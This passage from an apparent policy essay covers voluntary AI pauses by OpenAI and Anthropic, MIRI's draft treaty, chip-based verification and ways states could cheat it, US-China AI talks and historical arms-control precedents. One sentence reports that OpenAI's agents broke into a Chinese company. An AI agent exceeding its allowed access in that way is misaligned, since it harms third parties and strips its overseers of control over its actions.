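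The law lets companies stop alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They can also jointly ask Congress for rules, or for an exemption that would let them coordinate. After its summer pause, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" matters because stopping alone puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage, and without government help companies may not be able to make the agreement that would reduce it. Trump has shown little interest in helping. Condon reports that in September, after OpenAI's second stop, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

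### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company could try to reassure its rivals by publicly promising to stop under certain conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in a February 2026 revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

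Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. The revised policy still requires a delay when Anthropic has a lead over its competitors. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.

This is the problem from the payoff table, and Anthropic is right that if the most careful company drops out, the others decide how AI develops. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and the February revision showed rivals and the public that Anthropic would change its promise when competition made it too damaging to keep. In the second version of the game, such a promise would do little to convince a rival that the chance of restraint was above two-thirds.

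OpenAI kept its promise to pause at the critical level, at least in part, and the written commitment probably helped. But OpenAI also judged whether Astra had reached that level and when its safeguards were good enough to continue, and it announced in the same August statement that it would revise the framework. Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay both came after it had weakened its policy. Mowshowitz observes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Its written policy is a poor guide to when it will do so.

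### From weeks to years

The stops of 2026 disprove the strongest claim against voluntary pauses, that competition makes them impossible. OpenAI halted training and testing of its best models within days of a problem, and Anthropic delayed a major run without any incident prompting it. Both companies survived, and neither waited for the other to agree.

A long stop would be much harder, and not just in proportion to its length. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay could use up about half of it. The six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter would leave the company three months behind, unless its rivals also stopped. Anthropic's own policy would then no longer require it to wait.

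The summer stops may also have set OpenAI and Anthropic back less than it seemed, since the two companies probably paused some training at overlapping times, without any public agreement to do so. Each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. Companies cannot count on their pauses overlapping by luck for a year.

In every case so far, the company also had a specific job to finish, such as fixing a security flaw, installing monitoring or protecting its weights, and could decide for itself when the job was done. Supporters of a global halt want companies to stop until someone solves a problem that may have no known solution. No company has yet acted on a promise like Amodei's to stop if safe AI proved impossible. One that did would have to leave its chips idle, or use them for something else, while its rivals overtook it.

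## Whether a halt could be checked and enforced

A company or government would be more willing to leave its chips idle if it could confirm that its rivals had done the same. Most proposals for confirming this focus on chips, because the other things a developer needs are hard to count. People can copy code and data in minutes, researchers carry their methods in their heads, and electricity has many other uses. Advanced chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a frontier model needs many thousands of them.

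### From lithography machines to data centres

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc. The most advanced processors need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. Fabrication plants use these machines to produce the processors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of this market at around 90%, and they think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Nvidia designs most of the finished chips, and data centre operators install them by the thousand.

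| Step | What inspectors could count | What governments could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines sold, and the plants that have them | New machines, spare parts and servicing |
| Fabrication | Processors leaving each plant | Production for buyers outside an agreement |
| Memory | Memory units, compared with the number of AI chips that should contain them | Memory for unregistered chips |
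| Assembly and sale | Serial numbers and sales records | Exports |
| Data centres | Installed chips, electricity use and heat | Permission to operate |

Withholding chips works faster than withholding the machines that make them, but the effect does not last as long. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a country that could no longer buy them would gradually lose computing power unless it had its own plants to make replacements. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. China already makes some notable AI chips, and the bottlenecks in chip production are likely to loosen further.

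Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size has its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

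### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work on the technical governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's research group. Their proposal, from November 2025, includes the full text of a 15-article treaty. They want to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades, while people keep using today's AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the case for the agreement in May. The team describes the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

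The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, and its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Article IV limits training by the number of operations:

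| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The 10²⁴ limit is far below the frontier. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and methods keep improving. Governments could not recall older models with open weights, so the 10²³ limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

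Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. An unregistered group of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to perform 10²⁴, and about 1,000 years to complete a training run like Grok 4's. But it could exceed the limit on further training of an old model in about 73 days, so that limit would be much easier to break in secret.

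Articles VI and VII deal with making and using chips. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In the data centres, they could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work operators had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

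Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Scientists could not develop training methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, or more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech.

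Article X allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. However, the Executive Council, which would include the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A similar rule would fix the draft if both governments accepted it.

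Governments have failed to agree on inspections before. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 only the number of yearly on-site inspections divided the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only the large data centres that each side can see from space.

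### What would happen to violators

Article XII sets out the response to anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including states that never signed. Governments would normally start with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment first.

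MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the plants that make them and access to cloud computing can detect and deter AI development elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for a small country that imports its chips, but much less so for the United States or China, since neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres and risk a nuclear war. If one of them broke the agreement, the more realistic penalty is that the other would start training again.

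That threat depends on how much warning each side would have. By the draft's figures, a country that expelled its inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens the warning time. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of the chips in the meantime.

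AI researcher David Krueger prefers something closer to that option. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he argued that the most robust way to stop development is to stop building the chips and the factories that produce them. He considers technical verification more complicated and less reliable. A production stop would be easier to check, but on its own it would leave existing chips running until they wore out.

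### Methods of verification

Researchers generally want to combine several methods, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images can supplement them.

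The table shows how close each method is to being ready for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the estimate for whistleblowers and interviews, and Scher and colleagues give the estimate for chip security.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Where chips are, and whether they are on | Possible now; the draft allows 120 days for a first register |
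| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | In use now, but weak for small sites |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and hidden chips | In use now |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Less than a year to set up |
| Power sensors on chips | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Early experiments |
| Network taps | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Pilot systems |
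| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip did | Basic versions exist; two to five years for versions that could resist a state |

Installation would add to the time estimated for chip security. Once engineers have a secure design, Scher and colleagues expect owners to need another one to two years to retrofit chips whose location is known, while replacing the chips could take about four years. The whole process could therefore take three to nine years. Less secure versions could be ready within months, but they would offer little protection against a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

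The power sensors have produced some encouraging results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a graphics processor's electric current, using a coil that works without the operator's help. He gave a detection program examples of only permitted activity, either an idle chip or one running a model, and tested whether it could detect training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. When he alternated training with permitted work, the program caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

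The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a small sample, but at the same rate, separate sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look instead for alarms on many chips at once, because training a large model occupies thousands of them together. The more serious weakness is that an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors record permitted work, and the program could learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that it could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips during the recording.

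A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer they trust and check whether the results match. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The field is still small. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on such methods in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

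### Why a complete shutdown is easier to check

Confirming that a data centre is off takes less technology than working out what a running one is doing. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. On this view, a halt could be checked even with immature technology, but people would lose access to existing AI.

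Governments could allow companies to run existing models but not train new ones, a middle option between a shutdown and normal operation. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in this option among verification researchers. She warns against relying on it alone because checking that training stays within a limit, though harder, would allow some training to continue. MIRI's draft would require this harder check because it permits monitored training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations.

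Secrecy is another obstacle. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown is workable now, but reports the sceptics' objection that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues study several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write in their summary that they made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to make their conclusions more robust. A shutdown also largely avoids the secrecy problem, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without seeing any of its data.

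A slowdown can tolerate larger verification errors than a halt. Dean and Larsen think audits of how companies use their chips could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, though their basic method would not be robust enough to achieve this. An error of 6% would hardly affect an agreement to cut capabilities research by two-thirds. Under a halt, however, 6% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 100,000, would be enough for another training run like Grok 4's in two months.

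### Chips outside the system

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the basic way to cheat on almost any limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Many such chips could already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a register that missed only 2% would leave out about 120,000.

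Smuggled chips are harder to trace than chips sold legally, because sales records do not show who has them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Chinese police could find many of them through informants and sting operations if their government wanted them to. If the government wanted to hide the chips, foreign inspectors would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and the electricity use of any large site.

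Small sites would take the longest to find. The draft requires a complete register within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to continue for up to two years. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe in their RAND paper would be of limited help, because the paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller projects could fall within the sensors' margin of error and go undetected.

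Someone could also cheat by dividing one training run among many small sites. The draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them. Eight hidden clusters of 16 H100s could exceed the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three months, and the chips would have cost around $4 million in 2025. This assumes that the clusters lose no time exchanging data, which is optimistic over ordinary internet connections. Even so, a determined group could plausibly exceed the limit undetected.

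Repeating Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 1,000 such clusters. They would cost roughly $500 million and need staff at 1,000 sites, any of whom might reveal the project. With a low limit, governments might therefore miss a small violation, but they would have a good chance of catching one large enough to compete with frontier models.

### How a fixed limit wears away

Better training methods reduce that margin every year. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every h months. After t months, the same number of operations achieves what would have taken 2^(t/h) times as many at the start.

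Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, so h is about 7.6 months. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who considered values of h from about 5 to 14 months plausible. The table also shows what would happen if restrictions on research halved the speed of improvement, raising h to 15.2 months.

| Time since the limit took effect | Gain if h = 7.6 months | Gain if h = 15.2 months |
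|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 5 times |
| 5 years | about 240 times | 15 times |

Grok 4's training used 500 times as many operations as the draft allows, so the number needed to train a model that good would have to halve about nine times to meet the limit. At the estimated speed, a developer could legally train such a model after about five years and eight months. At half that speed, it would take a little over 11 years. Some of this time has already passed, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and methods have kept improving.

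The real margin could shrink faster, because Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023, before AI agents did much research. If agents have since doubled the speed of improvement, the gap would close in less than three years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention during a halt could undermine the limit with little warning.

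The calculation also leaves out much of what developers gain after pre-training, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text (perplexity). The draft limits further training of old models, but not giving them better instructions or more computing time per answer, because neither changes a model's weights.

People can now get around the draft by using existing models to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. That judgement is out of date, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and OpenAI's agents complete research tasks that take skilled people days. Inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether they are training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more intrusive monitoring, and that checking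 might eventually become impossible if governments waited too long.

### Lower limits, less research or a shorter delay

Governments could respond to better methods by lowering the limit. To keep the same margin, they would have to divide both the limit and the size of cluster that owners must register by three every year. The registration threshold would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to start monitoring powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

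A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds thinks it may be possible to build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 chip could perform in about 27 hours. No government could realistically enforce a limit that low, so the reader wants a plan that does not depend on one. If the reader is right about the number, controlling chips cannot permanently prevent superintelligence, however well inspectors do their work.

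MIRI's draft would restrict research so that methods stop improving. This would help, because the limit lasts twice as long if methods improve half as fast. But it is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new training method without producing heat that a satellite could detect. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a large secret laboratory, but probably not a small group of loyal researchers. The estimate of a few hundred critical people is also less reassuring now that AI agents can do part of their work.

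Restrictions would have to slow the improvement in methods by about 70% for the draft's limit to keep new models below Grok 4's level for 20 years. Nobody knows whether they could slow it that much. A substantial slowdown is plausible, because governments can outlaw publication and funding and most researchers would obey. But progress can come in sudden jumps, so even a large average slowdown would not guarantee 20 years.

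The remaining option is to accept a delay, which would be much easier for inspectors to verify. A five-year halt could begin with inspectors and satellites watching the large data centres, where most of the chips are, while engineers finished more precise monitoring tools. It could work despite some smuggling and a few hidden clusters, as long as governments caught anyone who gathered tens of thousands of chips. Supporters who want to prevent superintelligence for decades also need the research ban to work, and no existing method can verify that with much confidence.

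## Whether rival states would agree

Even a halt that inspectors could verify needs governments to agree to it, and the two whose consent matters most, the United States and China, are rivals. Each knows that it will lose military and economic ground if it stops developing AI while the other continues, so neither stops. Trump and Johnson made a version of this argument in September, and many people who fear superintelligence find it hard to answer.

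### What the objection assumes

Amodei accepts a limited form of the objection. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. Amodei believes those projects would take risks American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those risks did not lead to disaster, he writes, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

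Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop on its own, but he asks what a country would be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots in its factories, and a drone fleet also needs minerals, production lines and trained crews. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that a Chinese system would obey the Chinese government.

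A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a government values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at v and a loss of control at 0. If it stops and the rival carries on alone, the chance of losing control is r. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, but the extra haste raises the chance of losing control to R. Its choices are then worth:

stopping alone: (1 − r)v

racing: (1 − R)(1 + v)/2

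If r is 20% and v is 0.5, meaning that a government considers a rival's victory half as good as its own, racing is the better choice unless it raises the danger above about 47%. If the government minds a rival's victory much less, with v at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest for a government that dreads its rival's victory and thinks haste adds little danger. Both seem true of Trump, judging by his response to the September appeals.

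The objection also applies only if one country stops alone. If both countries stop and neither cheats, neither loses ground to the other. But a joint halt would keep American companies ahead, which gives China a different reason to refuse.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who supported the talks partly because they would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That is a sensible reason for the United States to attend, but it may also make Chinese officials careful about what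 they reveal.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in its seventh point. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. None of the eight points limits what anyone may train or release.

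*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese version alongside the White House's, which uses almost the same words but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in Yudkowsky's or Sanders's sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text still says "AI".

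The incident channel is the most practical result. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing might reasonably have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents were responsible. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

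*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could make both countries' models safer, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that it carries no commitment to slow development.

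Bessent said the leaders agreed at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so it leaves companies free to make AI more capable.

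BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety management but gives no details of the guardrails. It also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with interest but did not go into a definition, which any ban on it would need first. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

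### What Chinese officials and developers say

Xi has sounded more cautious about AI than Trump. During the September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But keeping AI under human control is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. A few days later, China described its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

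Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). If Chinese leaders share this suspicion, they may see an American request to slow down as an attempt to protect the United States' lead.

China's largest developers have not publicly sought a slowdown like the one their American rivals proposed in September. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. But Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University,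 signed that year's Statement on Superintelligence.

This evidence is thin, and it can't show what Chinese leaders would accept in private, because governments rarely announce concessions before a negotiation. It does suggest that China would readily join safety talks but would want something substantial in return for accepting a limit.

### Cooperating on safety while withholding chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to BigGo Finance, it has tightened the rules several times, has also loosened them, and tightened them again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left the chip dispute unresolved. American officials were therefore making it harder for China to build AI in the same month that they were asking it to share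 its methods for testing AI.

The restrictions seem to slow Chinese companies. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes two executives. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that its difficulty was the ban on advanced chips. In 2025, Wang Qi of Tencent called the shortage of computing resources the most severe problem. Both have an interest in persuading the United States to lift the restrictions, but an executive who wanted to reassure investors would have good reason to deny the problem.

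Amodei thinks the United States should cooperate on safety and keep its export controls. In his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up the incident hotline and again called for "holding the line on export controls". The two policies are consistent if American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because limiting China's chips lengthens that lead and allows more time for safety work. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026) reported that in January he compared a decision to allow some exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also wants the US government to tighten controls on computing power and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. These policies would also help the company commercially.

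The Cold War offers some support for restricting a rival's access to technology while negotiating limits with it. From about 1950, the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. They kept these restrictions in place while the superpowers signed a test ban and several treaties limiting nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union could build its own warheads and was roughly equal to the United States when it signed the main limits on missiles, whereas China would be signing an AI agreement while behind the United States.

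Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect this to be the main obstacle. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. If that threat includes chip export controls, their plan conflicts with Amodei's, because China gains nothing by agreeing if the United States intends to keep the controls whatever China does.

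Agreement also depends on the type of limit. Under a speed limit like Amodei's, both countries would advance at the same maximum rate and China would stay behind. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, such as OpenAI's first threshold, Chinese developers could catch up and then stop at the same level as the Americans, so China should prefer a ceiling. American officials would have to decide whether they valued their lead more than the ceiling, and so far they have shown no sign of wanting to give up that lead.

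Export controls can also make a later agreement harder to enforce. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would lose some of their leverage if it succeeded. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, raises the more immediate danger that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to sabotage American projects if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage and wanted to act before it was too late. Amodei's argument accounts for the extra time a longer lead would give the United States to be careful, but not for the risk that it would provoke China into acting recklessly.

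The two governments could prepare for an agreement without settling the question of chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use the existing dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Some verification tools would take years to build, so starting early would help even if neither government yet wanted a limit.

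### The United Nations and the G20

Other governments were more willing to discuss limits at the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which he runs. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. By his account, the declaration sets no limit on development.

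On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. This was the closest to a request for slower development, but a secretary-general cannot order anyone to comply. The same day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would limit what a company could build. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

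Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical measures. He asked every country to license AI companies, halt work on recursive self-improvement and close its market to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Other countries could close their markets without American or Chinese consent. A group of them with enough customers could make unsafe development less profitable, although it could not stop a company from using a model in-house or a government from paying for one.

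The next attempt will come from the United Kingdom, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which a strict rule on human oversight could forbid. As announced, though, the Compact does not limit training or capability. The G20 works by consensus, so a stricter version would need the agreement of both the United States and China, which are members.

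### Five precedents

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. She also cited US regulators, who blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, although the disease killed around 500,000 people a year. She used these examples to dispute a claim often made by people who doubt that states will ever agree, that nobody has halted anything so valuable. Grace also argued that countries sometimes hold back without a treaty, even where going ahead might make them more competitive.

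Five cases come closest to what supporters of a pause want.

| Case | What stopped | How anyone checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Peers and funders; no inspections | July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules |
| US pause on gain-of-function research | New federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Officials reviewed grants | October 2014 to December 2017 |
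| Restraint on heritable genome editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | National laws, ethics committees and journalists | A scientist in China broke it in 2018; most countries still forbid it |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors and aircraft | Since 1963 among the original parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections | In force since 1975; the Soviet Union broke it from the start |

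The Asilomar pause is the best precedent for a voluntary stop. Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that might create dangerous microbes, and researchers appear to have complied. About 140 people then met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The field was small, most of it depended on public grants, and scientists had to wait only seven months. There was also almost no industry to oppose the pause, since Genentech, the company that first turned genetic engineering into a major business, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended.

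The US government's pause on gain-of-function research was narrow. It affected 21 projects, 10 of which officials later let continue, and laboratories with private or foreign money could ignore it. The pause held because the government was withholding its own money, which required no one else's agreement. A government could similarly refuse to buy from AI companies that rejected its conditions, but those companies have many other customers.

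Genome editing is a better test of whether rivals will hold back, because a country might expect to gain from healthier or more able citizens. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until they knew the method was safe and society broadly approved. In 2018, after a journalist found the Chinese scientist He Jiankui's plans in a public registry of trials, He revealed that twin girls had already been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, even though China could have treated his work as a head start.

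However, few people stood to make money from He Jiankui's experiment, and doctors could avoid many inherited diseases by selecting embryos instead of editing them. The case suggests that countries can share a taboo without a treaty, but it also shows that one determined person can break it before anyone notices. That breach harmed a few children, but if supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, a single breach of a halt could be enough for a catastrophe.

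### Agreements between military rivals

The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are closer precedents for an AI agreement, because the parties were preparing for a possible war with one another. Both came after an informal pause on nuclear testing had failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty or inspections, and the pause lasted almost three years. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing on a scale that required long preparation, and two months later it set off the largest man-made explosion in history.

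The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted because the parties could detect violations from outside each other's territory. Fallout had also frightened their citizens, and each side could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. The two superpowers carried out more than 1,000 further tests. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

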